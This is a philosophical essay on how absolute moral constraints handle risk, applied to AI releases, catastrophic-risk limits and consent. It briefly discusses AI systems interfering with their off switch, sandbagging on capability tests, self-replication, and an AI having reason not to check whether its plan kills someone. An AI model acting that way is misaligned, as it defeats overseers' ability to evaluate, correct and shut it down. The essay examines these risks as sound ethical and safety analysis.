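The objection is more serious for a moral theory, especially one with absolute constraints. With a limit of 5 per cent, saving a thousand lives might justify an act with a 4.9 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, while saving a million could not justify one with a 5.1 per cent chance. Nothing important seems to change between 4.9 and 5.1 per cent. A deontologist could soften the jump by making the limit vague, but she would still have to say roughly where it falls and why. She would also need different limits for different constraints. As Tarsney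 notes, a limit of about 50 per cent may seem tolerable for minor wrongs, but surely not for a judge who thinks there is a 49 per cent chance that the man she is sentencing is innocent.

### Two Skiers

Even a well-chosen probability threshold causes problems when an agent acts more than once. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) show this in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with a case of two skiers coming down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You believe that you ought to kill someone who is trying to murder others, but that you must never kill someone who endangers them innocently. You don't know whether either skier realises what he is doing.

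Suppose that the limit is 5 per cent and that each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Each shot passes. But the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so if you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is 7.84 per cent. In general, if each skier has a probability *p* of being innocent, the chance of at least one wrongful killing is

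1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*²

In the agglomeration problem, shooting each of the two skiers is permissible on its own, but shooting both is not. With a limit of 5 per cent, this happens whenever *p* is between about 2.5 and 5 per cent.

Sometimes it makes sense to permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Huemer describes a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but which explodes if she cuts both. Cutting one wire changes what happens when she cuts the other. The skiers are different, because shooting one doesn't affect whether the other is innocent or whom he will kill. The threshold view violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which is that if each of two acts is all right whether or not you do the other, then it is all right to do both.

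A deontologist might reply that we should judge each shot only on its own. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you could kill both skiers with one bullet. This single act has a 7.84 per cent chance of killing someone innocent, so the limit forbids it. It would be absurd if you were allowed to save all twenty people with two bullets but not with one.

Tarsney answers that you are making two choices even if you fire only once, because you could have shot either skier and spared the other. But he admits that this doesn't help if you can only shoot both or neither. You would then have to let twenty people die, even though you could have saved them all if you could shoot the skiers one at a time.

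Developers of AI agents face the same question about what counts as one act. Suppose that each test of an agent has a 1 per cent chance of letting it reach an outsider's computer, and that the limit is 5 per cent. If we judge the tests separately, the developer may run any number of them. If we judge them together, the sixth test raises the total risk to almost 6 per cent, above the limit. An engineer who starts a thousand agents with one command is like the marksman with one bullet, and whether she may start them shouldn't depend on how many commands she uses.

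### A limit for each person

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) think the problem comes from adding together risks to different people. If a constraint protects individuals, it should depend on what an individual is entitled to object to. The first skier can object to a 4 per cent chance that you will wrongfully kill him. He can't add the second skier's 4 per cent to his complaint, because it isn't a risk to him. So the limit applies to each rights-holder separately. The risk to each skier is below it, so you may shoot both, with two bullets or with one.

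This reply fits well with the idea of a right against risk, since a right belongs to somebody. It also explains why the number of bullets doesn't matter. It handles repeated risks to one person less well. Huemer points out, as do Jackson and Smith, that two acts can each expose the same person to a risk just below the limit. Suppose a developer runs two tests, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of leaking the same patient's medical records. Each risk is below the limit, but the patient faces a 7.84 per cent chance of at least one leak. Huemer allows that such cases are rarer than those in which the risks fall on different people. With frontier models, though, they are the normal case, because every release exposes the same population.

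Huemer's other objection is that the limit ignores how many people are exposed to a risk. Suppose the limit is a 5 per cent chance of death for each person, and a company can pursue either of two projects with the same very large benefit. The first exposes 1,000 people to a 4 per cent chance of death each, so we should expect 40 of them to die. The second exposes only one person, to a 6 per cent chance. The limit allows the first project and forbids the second.

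In his own, harsher example, Joe is fighting a just war and the limit is 10 per cent. Joe can end the war in three ways, each of which will save many times more lives than it takes.

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10 per cent chance that they are all innocent and a 90 per cent chance that they are all combatants.
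- He can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

Nearly everyone would think the first option is the least bad and the third is by far the worst. But only the first option exposes anyone to more than a 10 per cent risk of wrongful death. If Joe had to choose between shooting the brother and destroying a city, the per-person limit would require him to destroy a city. He could keep almost any massacre within the limit by choosing his victims at random from a large enough pool.

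A defender could reply that an act within the limit isn't automatically right, because its benefits must still justify the forty deaths. That is true, but whenever the benefits are large enough to justify them, the view allows the forty deaths and still forbids imposing a 6 per cent risk on one person for the same benefits. The defender could sensibly add a second limit on the total number of expected deaths. But no individual has a complaint about a total, so she would have to give up the idea that the constraint rests only on individual objections.

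The driverless fleet shows the appeal of the per-person limit. Suppose the fleet exposes each of a million pedestrians to an independent one-in-a-million chance of death every year. The chance that it kills at least one of them in a year is about 63 per cent. A 5 per cent limit on the chance of killing *anyone* would ban the fleet, even if human drivers would have killed ten times as many people. The per-person limit allows it, which seems right if the benefits are good enough.

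Now suppose that a frontier model has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk is 2 per cent, so the model passes a per-person limit of 5 per cent. It also passes a 5 per cent limit on the chance of killing anyone, because everyone would die together and the chance of at least one death is still 2 per cent. This second limit would ban the fleet, which we should expect to kill one person a year, but allow the model, whose expected death toll is 160 million (2 per cent of eight billion). Neither limit takes account of how many people would die at once. Any acceptable limit on catastrophic risk would have to be far lower than a limit on ordinary fatal accidents.

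### The Faust parameter

Some people have nonetheless proposed an acceptable probability of catastrophe. In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". He was working on safety at OpenAI at the time and hoped that a later model might prove the Riemann hypothesis or find the true quantum theory of gravity.

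Some readers took 2 per cent, the risk he would tolerate, to be his estimate of the danger. He corrected them in a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but then gave about the same figure as his estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

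Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses the term more broadly, for the probability of extinction above which a person would think the risk justifies halting AI development. On either definition, the parameter describes the risk one person would accept. It doesn't follow that she may impose that risk on everyone else, and someone less interested in quantum gravity might reasonably accept much less.

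Häggström doesn't give a numerical threshold of his own. He would accept a probability of 10⁻³⁰, because he thinks crossing a street has a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. (A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.) He is much less comfortable with one in a million, because a model with that chance of killing eight billion people has an expected death toll of 8,000. But he doesn't treat that figure as decisive, since decision theorists disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. His limit is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. That estimate is his own judgement, and he admits that others can contest it.

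Häggström's more important point, which does not depend on this estimate, is that the risk accumulates across releases. If 2 per cent is an acceptable risk for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. He says that after a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below half at the 35th release, to 49.3 per cent.

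This is the agglomeration problem again, with everyone alive in the position of the patient whose records are put at risk twice. It is a strong objection to using Aaronson's figure as a test for individual models. It doesn't apply to his original parameter, which is a risk accepted once in exchange for all the answers, not again with each release.

### Are the risks independent?

The calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 4 per cent chance that the methods developers use to control their models don't work, and that if they don't, each release has an even chance of causing a catastrophe. The first release then carries a risk of 0.04 × 0.5, or 2 per cent, as before. But if nothing goes wrong, we have some evidence that the methods work, and the risk from the second release falls to about 1 per cent. The total risk never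 exceeds 4 per cent, however many releases follow.

How fast risks accumulate therefore depends on how much evidence surviving one release gives us about the next. If one company's model proves harmless, a rival's model of similar ability is more likely to be harmless too, so Häggström's list of releases probably counts some dangers more than once. But a model that could not have taken over the world gives us little evidence about how a model capable of it would behave. Häggström thinks developers' tests seem to have worked so far mainly because no model has been capable enough to challenge them. If the risk per release rises with capability, the cumulative risk could pass one half well before the 35th release.

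Denying that the risks are independent does less to rescue the 2 per cent rule than it seems to. Suppose that developers re-estimate the risk before each release, taking every earlier survival into account, and release the model whenever the estimate is 2 per cent or less. If the estimate is 2 per cent each time, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵ whether or not the risks are independent, because each estimate already accounts for the earlier survivals. The total risk stays low only if the models turn out to be safer than the rule requires.

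### Release, company, industry or year

Any fixed limit above zero has this consequence if developers keep taking the full permitted risk for long enough. For most technologies this might not matter much, because people survive the failures and learn from them. *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, a reply to Aaronson on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers ten technologies that each have an even chance of going badly. If they are like nuclear power, a handful of people die in accidents and everyone else lives in abundance. If they are like AI, humanity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving.

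One remedy is to limit the total and divide it up. If the whole series of 35 releases may carry a risk of no more than 2 per cent, each release gets about 0.058 per cent, or roughly one in 1,700. This would also stop developers from avoiding the limit by splitting a large step into many small ones. (Small steps may have merits of their own, since a developer can learn from each before taking the next.)

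A limit on total risk must specify whose risks count towards the total. Huemer raises this problem about criminal trials, where even very cautious courts will sooner or later punish someone innocent. If each juror must count only the risks she has taken herself, one jury might convict at 95 per cent certainty while another needs 99 per cent because its members convicted somebody else last month. If jurors must count everyone's risks, the standard of proof would rise with every trial held anywhere, until no court could convict. Both results are absurd, and Huemer concludes that limits on whole sequences of acts are not a promising solution.

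A separate risk limit for each AI company would not cap the total risk. If ten companies each used an allowance of 2 per cent, and the risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 18 per cent. Engineers could also get a new allowance by leaving to found another company. An industry-wide limit would cap the total, but careless companies might use up the allowance before a careful one had released anything.

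The second defect seems much less serious for AI than for trials. Each trial puts a different defendant at risk, and he can't complain that courts have convicted other people. But frontier releases all put the same people at risk, and what matters to them is their total risk, whichever company it comes from. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's reasoning for a limit per person therefore supports limiting each person's combined exposure to all developers. This may be unfair to a careful laboratory whose rivals have used up the permitted risk, but its complaint is against those rivals, not the public.

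A yearly limit suits the fleet because its crashes recur, an inspector can count them, and the company can lose its permit if the figure gets worse. For a catastrophe, a year is too short a period, because a limit of 2 per cent a year allows the cumulative probability to pass one half in the 35th year, just as the same limit per release does at the 35th release. The limit should cover the whole time the danger lasts.

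### What developers limit

Such a limit is hard to use, because nobody knows how to tell a model with a 0.058 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe from one with ten times that chance. Developers have mostly used other kinds of limits. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, OpenAI committed to testing its models in four areas, which Häggström lists as cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area and set rules for what it could do with models at each level, including whether it could release them. Häggström wrote in 2025 that Anthropic and Google had similar frameworks. OpenAI has since revised its framework, but it still used the High and Critical levels in 2026.

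These "risk levels", as OpenAI called them, describe what a model can do, such as help somebody build a weapon. The likelihood of harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it, and how it tends to behave on its own, so two models at the same level could pose very different risks.

There is good reason to use capability levels, because a developer can test for them. But the developer must still decide which probability of harm is acceptable. A company that requires safeguards at the High level has judged that the chance of harm without them would be too great, but it hasn't stated the number. The objection from arbitrariness therefore still applies, though it is harder to see.

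The agglomeration problem applies here too. In OpenAI's first framework, a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any of the four areas. Suppose a Medium rating in one area means a 4 per cent chance of serious harm, and the chances are independent. A model rated Medium in all four areas would have about a 15 per cent chance of causing serious harm, but its overall rating would still be Medium. A model's rating also does not depend on how many models at the same level are already in use.

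Häggström has doubts about the tests themselves. Developers can't try every situation a model will meet after release, and users kept finding new capabilities in earlier models for months. A model might also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI listed sandbagging among the abilities it was studying but did not yet test for under the framework. A limit also protects people only if the developer stops on reaching it, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

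Häggström would require developers to demonstrate convincingly, before releasing a model, that the risk of catastrophe is small. This limit on probability puts the burden of proof in the right place, but someone still has to say what counts as small. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own. "Probably not" is compatible with a 40 per cent chance that it was. Without an estimate of how likely that capability was to lead to catastrophe, nobody could have said whether GPT-4 was within Aaronson's 2 per cent.

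## Weighing a possible violation against expected benefits

Probability thresholds leave out how many people would die and, above the limit, how much good the act would do. Expected value theory, the standard account of choice under risk, counts both because it weights every gain and loss by its probability. Several philosophers have tried to fit constraints into this kind of theory by giving violations their own weight, though the weights are hard to choose. Lee-Stronach (2018) explains in *Morality Under Risk* that the approach is attractive because permitting only "reasonable" or "acceptable" risks says little more than that permissible risks are permissible. If people state their weights, others can check whether their verdicts are consistent and see exactly what they disagree about.

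### Strict priority

An absolutist might give violations infinite weight, so that no amount of some lesser good could justify breaking a duty. The duty then has lexical priority over that good. Tarsney borrows a model in which violating an absolute duty has a utility of −∞ and fulfilling one has a utility of +∞. But −∞ multiplied by any probability above zero is still −∞, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing your neighbour is as bad as shooting him. And if every act has some chance of violating a duty and some chance of fulfilling one, the expected value of every act is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

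A better approach is to score each act with two numbers, one for expected violations and one for everything else, and to use the second only to break ties in the first. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody then scores much better than certainly killing them. But exact ties hardly ever happen. Suppose an ambulance driver has a 1.0 in a million chance of killing a pedestrian on one route and a 1.1 in a million chance on another, and the second route is ten minutes faster and would save her patient's leg. This rule requires her to take the slower route because its risk of killing someone is slightly lower.

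Decision theorists would say that strict priority violates continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some probability *p* that makes a gamble with chance *p* of A and 1 − *p* of C exactly as good as B. Let A be toast, B untoasted bread and C the death of your neighbour. With strict priority, any gamble that includes C is worse than untoasted bread, however close *p* is to 1, so no such *p* exists.

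Lee-Stronach proposes to fix this by ignoring very small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this strategy discounting and lists him among many philosophers who use it to help absolutists deal with risk. With a cut-off of one in a million, the chance that the toaster kills somebody counts as zero, so toast and bread rank equally on avoiding violations and you may have the toast. When the probability of a violation is above the cut-off, the duty keeps its strict priority.

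*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) raises two objections to discounting small probabilities. First, discounting ignores how bad the improbable outcome would be. If every probability below one in a million counts as zero, you have no reason to prefer a one-in-two-million chance of killing one person to the same chance of killing a billion. Second, when every option carries a risk above the cut-off, a discounter must choose the option least likely to kill somebody, even if a very slightly riskier one would also cure billions of headaches.

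Whether a probability counts as small also depends on how finely we describe the possibilities. A frontier model might cause a catastrophe by helping someone make a pathogen, by attacking power grids, or in many other ways. A developer who divided a 2 per cent risk into enough separate scenarios could ignore every one of them. A sensible discounter would add the scenarios together before applying the cut-off, but she would need a rule for which risks to add. If that rule left out risks from successive acts, the agglomeration problem would return.

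### Bounded values

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) defends absolutism within orthodox expected utility theory, including its continuity axiom. In the paper's example, someone would always save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. She could think that the value of preventing headaches approaches a ceiling as their number grows, and that a life is worth more than that ceiling. She therefore doesn't have to think that a life is infinitely valuable.

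The same idea can support a constraint against killing. Suppose that killing an innocent person costs 1,000 and that saving lives is worth at most 100, however many lives are saved. Then no rescue can justify a certain killing. But an act with a probability *p* of killing one person has an expected cost of only 1,000*p*, so a benefit worth *b* can justify it if

*p* < *b* / 1,000

Since *b* is never more than 100, the permissible risk can never exceed 10 per cent. Suppose the value of saving *n* lives is 100*n*/(*n* + 9). Saving one person is then worth 10, which justifies a risk of up to 1 per cent. Saving 91 people is worth 91 and justifies up to 9.1 per cent, while saving a million justifies just under 10 per cent. This approach improves on a probability threshold because the permissible risk rises smoothly with the benefit.

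The main problem is the ceiling itself. On these figures, saving 991 people for certain is worth 99.1, while a 99 per cent chance of saving a million is worth slightly less than 99. So we ought to save the 991, which is absurd. Neither option involves killing anyone, so the constraint isn't relevant. A different formula would change the numbers, but any ceiling has this effect once the groups are large enough. A constraint against killing needs a ceiling on the value of saving lives, which is much harder to believe in than a ceiling on the value of preventing headaches, where the idea is fairly plausible.

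Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2024), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, argue that even a ceiling on minor goods "poses myriad problems", although they find it more promising than infinite weights. Lee-Stronach's thesis deals with the spectrum problem. We can arrange harms in a series from a headache to death, with each harm only slightly worse than the one before. If some number of each harm were as bad as a single case of the next, then some number of headaches would be as bad as a death. To deny this, an absolutist has to say that at some point in the series, no number of one harm is as bad as a single case of the next, slightly worse harm.

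It is also unclear whether the ceiling applies to single acts or to whole projects. Suppose we expect a fleet of driverless cars to kill one person a year and to prevent 200 deaths that human drivers would have caused. If we judge each trip separately, each death prevented is worth 10, so the year's trips produce a total benefit of 2,000 and a harm of 1,000. If we judge the year's operation as a single decision, saving 200 lives is worth only about 96, and the harm is still 1,000. Running the fleet is then impermissible even though every trip is permissible. This is a new form of the agglomeration problem, caused here by the ceiling.

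### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney's approach requires only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, not exact weights. He explains it with two tickets for a coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. The Tails ticket is worse if the coin lands heads, but the two tickets are equally likely to pay at least $1, and only the Tails ticket can pay $2. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Choosing a dominated option seems hard to justify, since however good it might turn out to be, the other option is at least as likely to be that good.

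Tarsney applies this to the half-remembered promise to a friend, whom he calls Petunia. He ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: keeping a promise to help her paint her house, enjoying the match when there was no promise, painting when there was no promise, and breaking a promise. If he is equally likely to have promised or not, his chances are as follows.

| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | Painting | Going to the match |
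|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |
| Enjoying the match with no promise broken | 50% | 50% |
| Painting when there was no promise | 100% | 50% |
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |

Painting is at least as likely as going to the match to reach any given level, and more likely to reach some, so it dominates. If the chance that he promised falls to 49 per cent, painting no longer dominates, because it gives him a 49 per cent chance of reaching the second level, and going to the match gives him 51 per cent. The threshold is therefore 50 per cent. If there is also a one-in-three chance that his team will lose, which would make the match less enjoyable than painting, the threshold falls to 40 per cent.

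This is a good answer to the objection that any threshold is arbitrary, but it concerns promises, and a threshold of 50 per cent is far too high for killing. Tarsney says that avoiding dominated options is only a minimum requirement and that other principles may demand more caution. He also reports that when people are very uncertain about the overall value of their options, dominance can require them to avoid much smaller risks.

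In his simple cases, the argument also requires keeping a promise to be supremely good, not just breaking one to be supremely bad. Suppose instead that the safe option is merely neutral and the risky one would be beneficial if it broke no constraint. Then the safe option doesn't dominate unless a violation is certain, because only the risky option has a chance of doing better than neutral. Keeping a promise may well be an achievement, but someone who leaves a gun in a drawer hasn't done anything supremely good, even if firing it would have killed somebody. So it is doubtful that this argument gives us a threshold for killing.

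Tarsney replies to the case of the two skiers that you make two choices even if you fire only one bullet. His reply rests on a principle he calls Minimalism. Under this principle, whether a single choice is permissible depends on its own prospects, and a series of choices has no prospects of its own to assess. His reason is that deontologists won't tell one lie even to stop themselves from telling five later, so they don't trade off violations between choices. If each choice in a series is permissible, the series can't be forbidden for its total risk.

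He tests this with a chain of cases. Suppose you may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then presumably a thousand people in different places may each do this, and one person may do it a thousand times in her life, though she then has about a 99.996 per cent chance of killing somebody. If each act is the press of a button and she may press a thousand buttons one after another, she may also press them all at once, or press a master button that does the same thing. In the next case the separate buttons are gone, so she can only do all of it or none. The risks are then linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and finally she learns their names. She is now killing ten people she can name to save 10,000, which an absolutist forbids.

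Tarsney thinks the least bad place for an absolutist to stop is where there are no longer separate buttons. But it is hard to see why having a thousand buttons she isn't going to press should matter. A moderate deontologist doesn't need to stop anywhere, because she can say that saving 10,000 people justifies killing ten.

### Tenenbaum's alternative

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that deontologists should reject the multiplicative model, on which the rightness of an act depends on the products of probabilities and values. He agrees that probabilities matter. A driver taking food to a town with a famine may not cut through farmland where children often run about unseen, but at harvest time, when the children are strictly kept away, he may do so and probably must. This shows only that a higher risk can make an act wrong, not that we should multiply the risk by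 anything.

Multiplying a violation's seriousness by its probability makes sense for someone who wants to maximize something, but deontologists don't, so it is unclear what the product would measure. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that an act with a 10 per cent chance of being a lie is a tenth as disrespectful as a certain lie.

Tenenbaum also imagines a rescuer who can reach only one of two bays, with three people drowning in each. He has a 98 per cent chance of arriving in time at one bay and a 97 per cent chance at the other. Tenenbaum thinks the rescuer may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance, and that he may do the same with twenty people in each bay. That seems reasonable for twenty people. But with 10,000 in each bay, the extra percentage point would save a hundred more people on average, and tossing a coin would be frivolous. So the example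 doesn't count strongly against multiplying.

In Tenenbaum's own view, moral rules apply to what we do intentionally, and risk changes what we are doing. He gives three sample rules:

- Do not kill.
- Do not endanger someone's life except to secure a very significant good.
- You may impose trivial risks on others to secure small goods.

Killing, endangering and imposing a trivial risk are different kinds of act, though the boundaries between them are vague and don't simply correspond to ranges of probability. If Tenenbaum is a poor driver and a hopeless shot, a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than someone he fires at a few times from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering. Smith's example of the 100,000 revolvers supports the same conclusion.

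On this view, people have a duty to find things out. If your guest may be vegetarian, you have to ask her, even if you reason that she has always lived in Texas and so probably eats meat. If Tenenbaum promised his wife to do something and can't remember what, he should find out. But if he can't, and it isn't his fault, he no longer has a duty to keep the promise, though he may owe her an apology. He doesn't have to buy yogurt just because that is the most likely thing he promised to do. This is plausible if yogurt is only slightly more likely than anything else, but if he were 90 per cent sure it was yogurt, he should surely buy some, even if he didn't strictly know.

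Another of his examples shows how much Tenenbaum's view relies on knowledge. He charges children $20 to pet his llama, Larry, who he knows doesn't spit. Then he hears that llama saliva would leave one girl, Laura, in agony for the rest of her life. He has learned nothing new about Larry, but he should no longer let her pet him. Someone who multiplies probability by harm can easily explain why, since the possible harm is now much worse. Tenenbaum suggests that when the stakes rise, he may no longer know that Larry won't spit. But if how much evidence we need to know something depends on how bad a mistake would be, we are still weighing probability against harm when we decide what we know.

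Tenenbaum's treatment of repeated risks is more convincing. In his example, he takes his dog to an office where one colleague has an allergy that would be dangerous only if she were stuck in a lift with the dog. He doesn't know which colleague it is. He may take the dog up to his desk, but if he becomes the lift operator and keeps the dog with him all day, the total risk is significant. Tenenbaum says bringing the dog every day is a different act from taking it on a single ride, so the series can be wrong even though each ride is permissible. Similarly, a laboratory that plans to release a more capable model every six months has to justify the plan as well as each release.

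Like Huemer, he rejects a separate limit on the risk to each person. Such a limit would let you drive to the shops for running shoes even if your car released a virus that was almost certain to kill one random person somewhere in the world, because the risk to any particular person would be tiny.

The strongest reason to prefer Tenenbaum's approach may be that reckless acts can end well. Suppose A plays Russian roulette on the sleeping B. A theory that multiplies the weight of a violation by its probability counts a violation only if B dies. If the chamber is empty, the outcome is the same as if A had stayed at home. A still chose badly under this theory, because the gamble had a low expected value. But that doesn't explain why B has a complaint, since a man who gambles away his own savings also chooses badly without giving anyone else a complaint.

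To include B's being recklessly endangered in the outcome and give it a negative value, we would first have to decide whether A was reckless. That depends on the probabilities and on his reasons, so we would have to judge the risk before doing the calculation we meant to judge it with. A rule against endangering people applies directly to what A did, whether or not the gun went off.

### Barrington's absolutist AI

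Barrington proposes giving absolute constraints to AI systems themselves, and he doesn't rely on absolutism being true. His main argument is that if a system wants to kill millions of innocent people, the system is far more likely to be misaligned, meaning it doesn't behave as we want, than we are to really want those people killed. An absolute prohibition would therefore probably make it behave better. It would also protect us from a system that correctly calculated that it could increase total wellbeing by replacing humanity with creatures that are easier to make happy. A system with a duty not to interfere with its off switch would leave the switch alone even if it would rather keep running.

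His model is strict priority with rounding. The system rounds the expected weight of each act's violations to the nearest multiple of some number *n*, then uses ordinary expected value to break ties. If killing one person has a weight of −1 and *n* is 0.1, an act with a 4 per cent chance of killing someone has an expected weight of −0.04, which rounds to zero, so its benefits can justify it. A 6 per cent chance rounds to −0.1, so the act is forbidden if an alternative rounds to zero.

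Barrington rounds the expected weight, not the probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people has a weight of −1,000 rather than zero. This avoids his first objection to discounting and mostly avoids the second, since the weights of two options with almost the same risk will usually round to the same number.

But the model is still arbitrary. Barrington says only that the context determines *n*. If *n* is 0.1, no benefit can justify raising a risk from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent, but a large enough benefit can justify raising it from 5.1 to 14.9 per cent, because both of those risks round to −0.1.

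The agglomeration problem also remains. Barrington notes that an agent could split an act that is certain to kill someone into many acts that each have a small chance of doing so. He suggests that the rounding of probabilities might become finer once the agent has taken some risk. But a separate risk budget for each agent has the same defect as a separate limit for each company, because anyone can run a thousand copies of the agent, each with its own budget.

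Another of his examples reveals a more worrying problem. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and only one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If that chamber is under the hammer, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If it isn't, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nothing will happen if he doesn't. Suppose that a 1 per cent risk of killing one person is permissible. Then Ronnie ought to pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake. But if he knew whether the chamber under the hammer was loaded, he ought not to pull the trigger either way. He would certainly kill Amber if it was loaded, and he would frighten her for nothing if it was empty.

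Barrington accepts this result and thinks absolutists can explain it. The risk is small enough to be permissible, and the possible benefit still worth pursuing, only while Ronnie is uncertain. But this means Ronnie has a reason not to look in the chamber. If he looks, he won't fire, and there is a 1 per cent chance that many people will die as a result. An AI system built in this way could have a reason to avoid finding out whether its plan would kill somebody. People would want such a system to check, as Tenenbaum's duty to find out requires.

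The training method that Barrington suggests is more promising than his model. If a painkiller would cure a patient's headache but had a 50 per cent chance of killing him, trainers would ordinarily reward a system that prescribed it when the patient recovered and punish it heavily when he died. Barrington would have them punish the system even when the drug works, because the risk was unacceptable. This treats recklessness as wrong whatever the outcome, which no weighting of deaths and cures could do. He also suggests a two-part system, in which one part looks for valuable acts and the other vetoes those that are too risky. Both proposals require someone to decide how much risk is too much.

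Even a perfect model of this kind would only specify what the AI system should do. The system's developers would still have to decide whether releasing it is permissible, given that the training might have failed.

### A release under each approach

Suppose a laboratory could release a model that would save a million lives through medical research but has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. If the laboratory doesn't release it, neither will happen. The expected number of deaths is 800,000, so someone who simply maximised the expected number of lives saved would release the model.

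Strict priority forbids the release, and so does discounting with a cut-off of one in a million. With a cut-off of one in a thousand, discounting allows the release and leaves the 800,000 expected deaths out of the calculation.

With bounded values, the answer depends on how we count violations. If killing everyone is a single violation with a cost of 1,000, the expected cost is 0.1 and the benefit is almost 100, so the laboratory may release the model. It could do so even if the risk of extinction were 9 per cent. If killing everyone is eight billion violations, the expected cost is 800 million, and the laboratory may not release the model unless the risk is below about one in 80 billion. Counting the victims separately is much more plausible, since each has a claim not to be killed. But when we counted this way earlier, a fleet that saved 200 people for each one it killed was forbidden.

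Barrington designed his model for AI systems, but if we apply it to the laboratory, the release has a weight of −800,000. That would round to zero only if *n* were more than 1.6 million, so the model forbids the release. Stochastic dominance doesn't rule out the release, because a violation is far less likely than not. On its own, it wouldn't do so even if the chance of a violation were 49 per cent, so it is of little use for judging catastrophic risks.

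On Tenenbaum's view, the laboratory would be endangering everyone, which it may do only for a very significant good. His rule doesn't settle whether saving a million lives is significant enough, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle that without comparing the size of the risk with that of the benefit. His duty to find out is more useful, because it implies that if another six months of testing could show whether the model is dangerous, the laboratory should normally do the tests before releasing it. Someone maximising expected lives saved would wait only if the tests were expected to save more lives than would be lost through the delay.

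## Consent

Every way of weighing a release leaves the decision to the laboratory, although other people bear most of the risk. An obvious alternative is to ask those people for their consent. Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so of course you say no.

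The driver would wrong you by jumping anyway, even if he landed safely. If one of your relatives had said yes, her permission would cover only the risk to her. If the car might fall on the ship, he would have to ask the crew too.

In August 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was about to decide whether to release GPT-5, which the company released that month. Häggström compares him with the driver. The probability of a crash is known, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from an AI release. Far more is at stake with GPT-5. The driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty to hold back. The difference in stakes supports this less clearly than the others do, because GPT-5 might also do much more good than saving five minutes.

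Still, the driver has only three people to ask, while Altman would have to ask eight billion. Whether Altman wrongs them by not asking depends partly on whether anyone could ask that many people, and on what would count as their consent or refusal.

### What makes consent valid

To consent is to permit someone to do a particular thing that would otherwise wrong you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that bioethicists require doctors and researchers to get consent from a person who is competent to decide, has and understands the relevant information, and agrees voluntarily. Consent also covers an act only under a certain description. A patient who agrees to a blood test for anaemia has not agreed to let the hospital sequence her genome.

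People often consent to risks they don't understand. Those who join drug trials tend to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks, and a form that lists every serious risk may be too long for anyone to take in. Some philosophers think it is enough for a doctor to give the patient a fair chance to understand. Others think that a doctor who sees that the patient hasn't understood must at least try again. The second view seems right, and a software company that knows hardly anyone reads its terms of use is in the same position as that doctor.

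Coercion, on the usual definition, is a threat to make you seriously worse off than you are or should be unless you agree. It is harder to say whether consent is voluntary when every alternative is bad. The encyclopedia's example is a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. He has no decent alternative, but neither does a rich patient whose only cure has horrible side effects, and her doctor may surely treat her. One solution is that a lack of good options undermines consent only if the offer itself unfairly took them away, as a mugger's does. Laboratories sometimes argue that if they don't build a dangerous model, a less careful rival will. Someone might accept a laboratory's risk for that reason, but if the laboratories created the race, her agreement is a bit like a mugging victim's.

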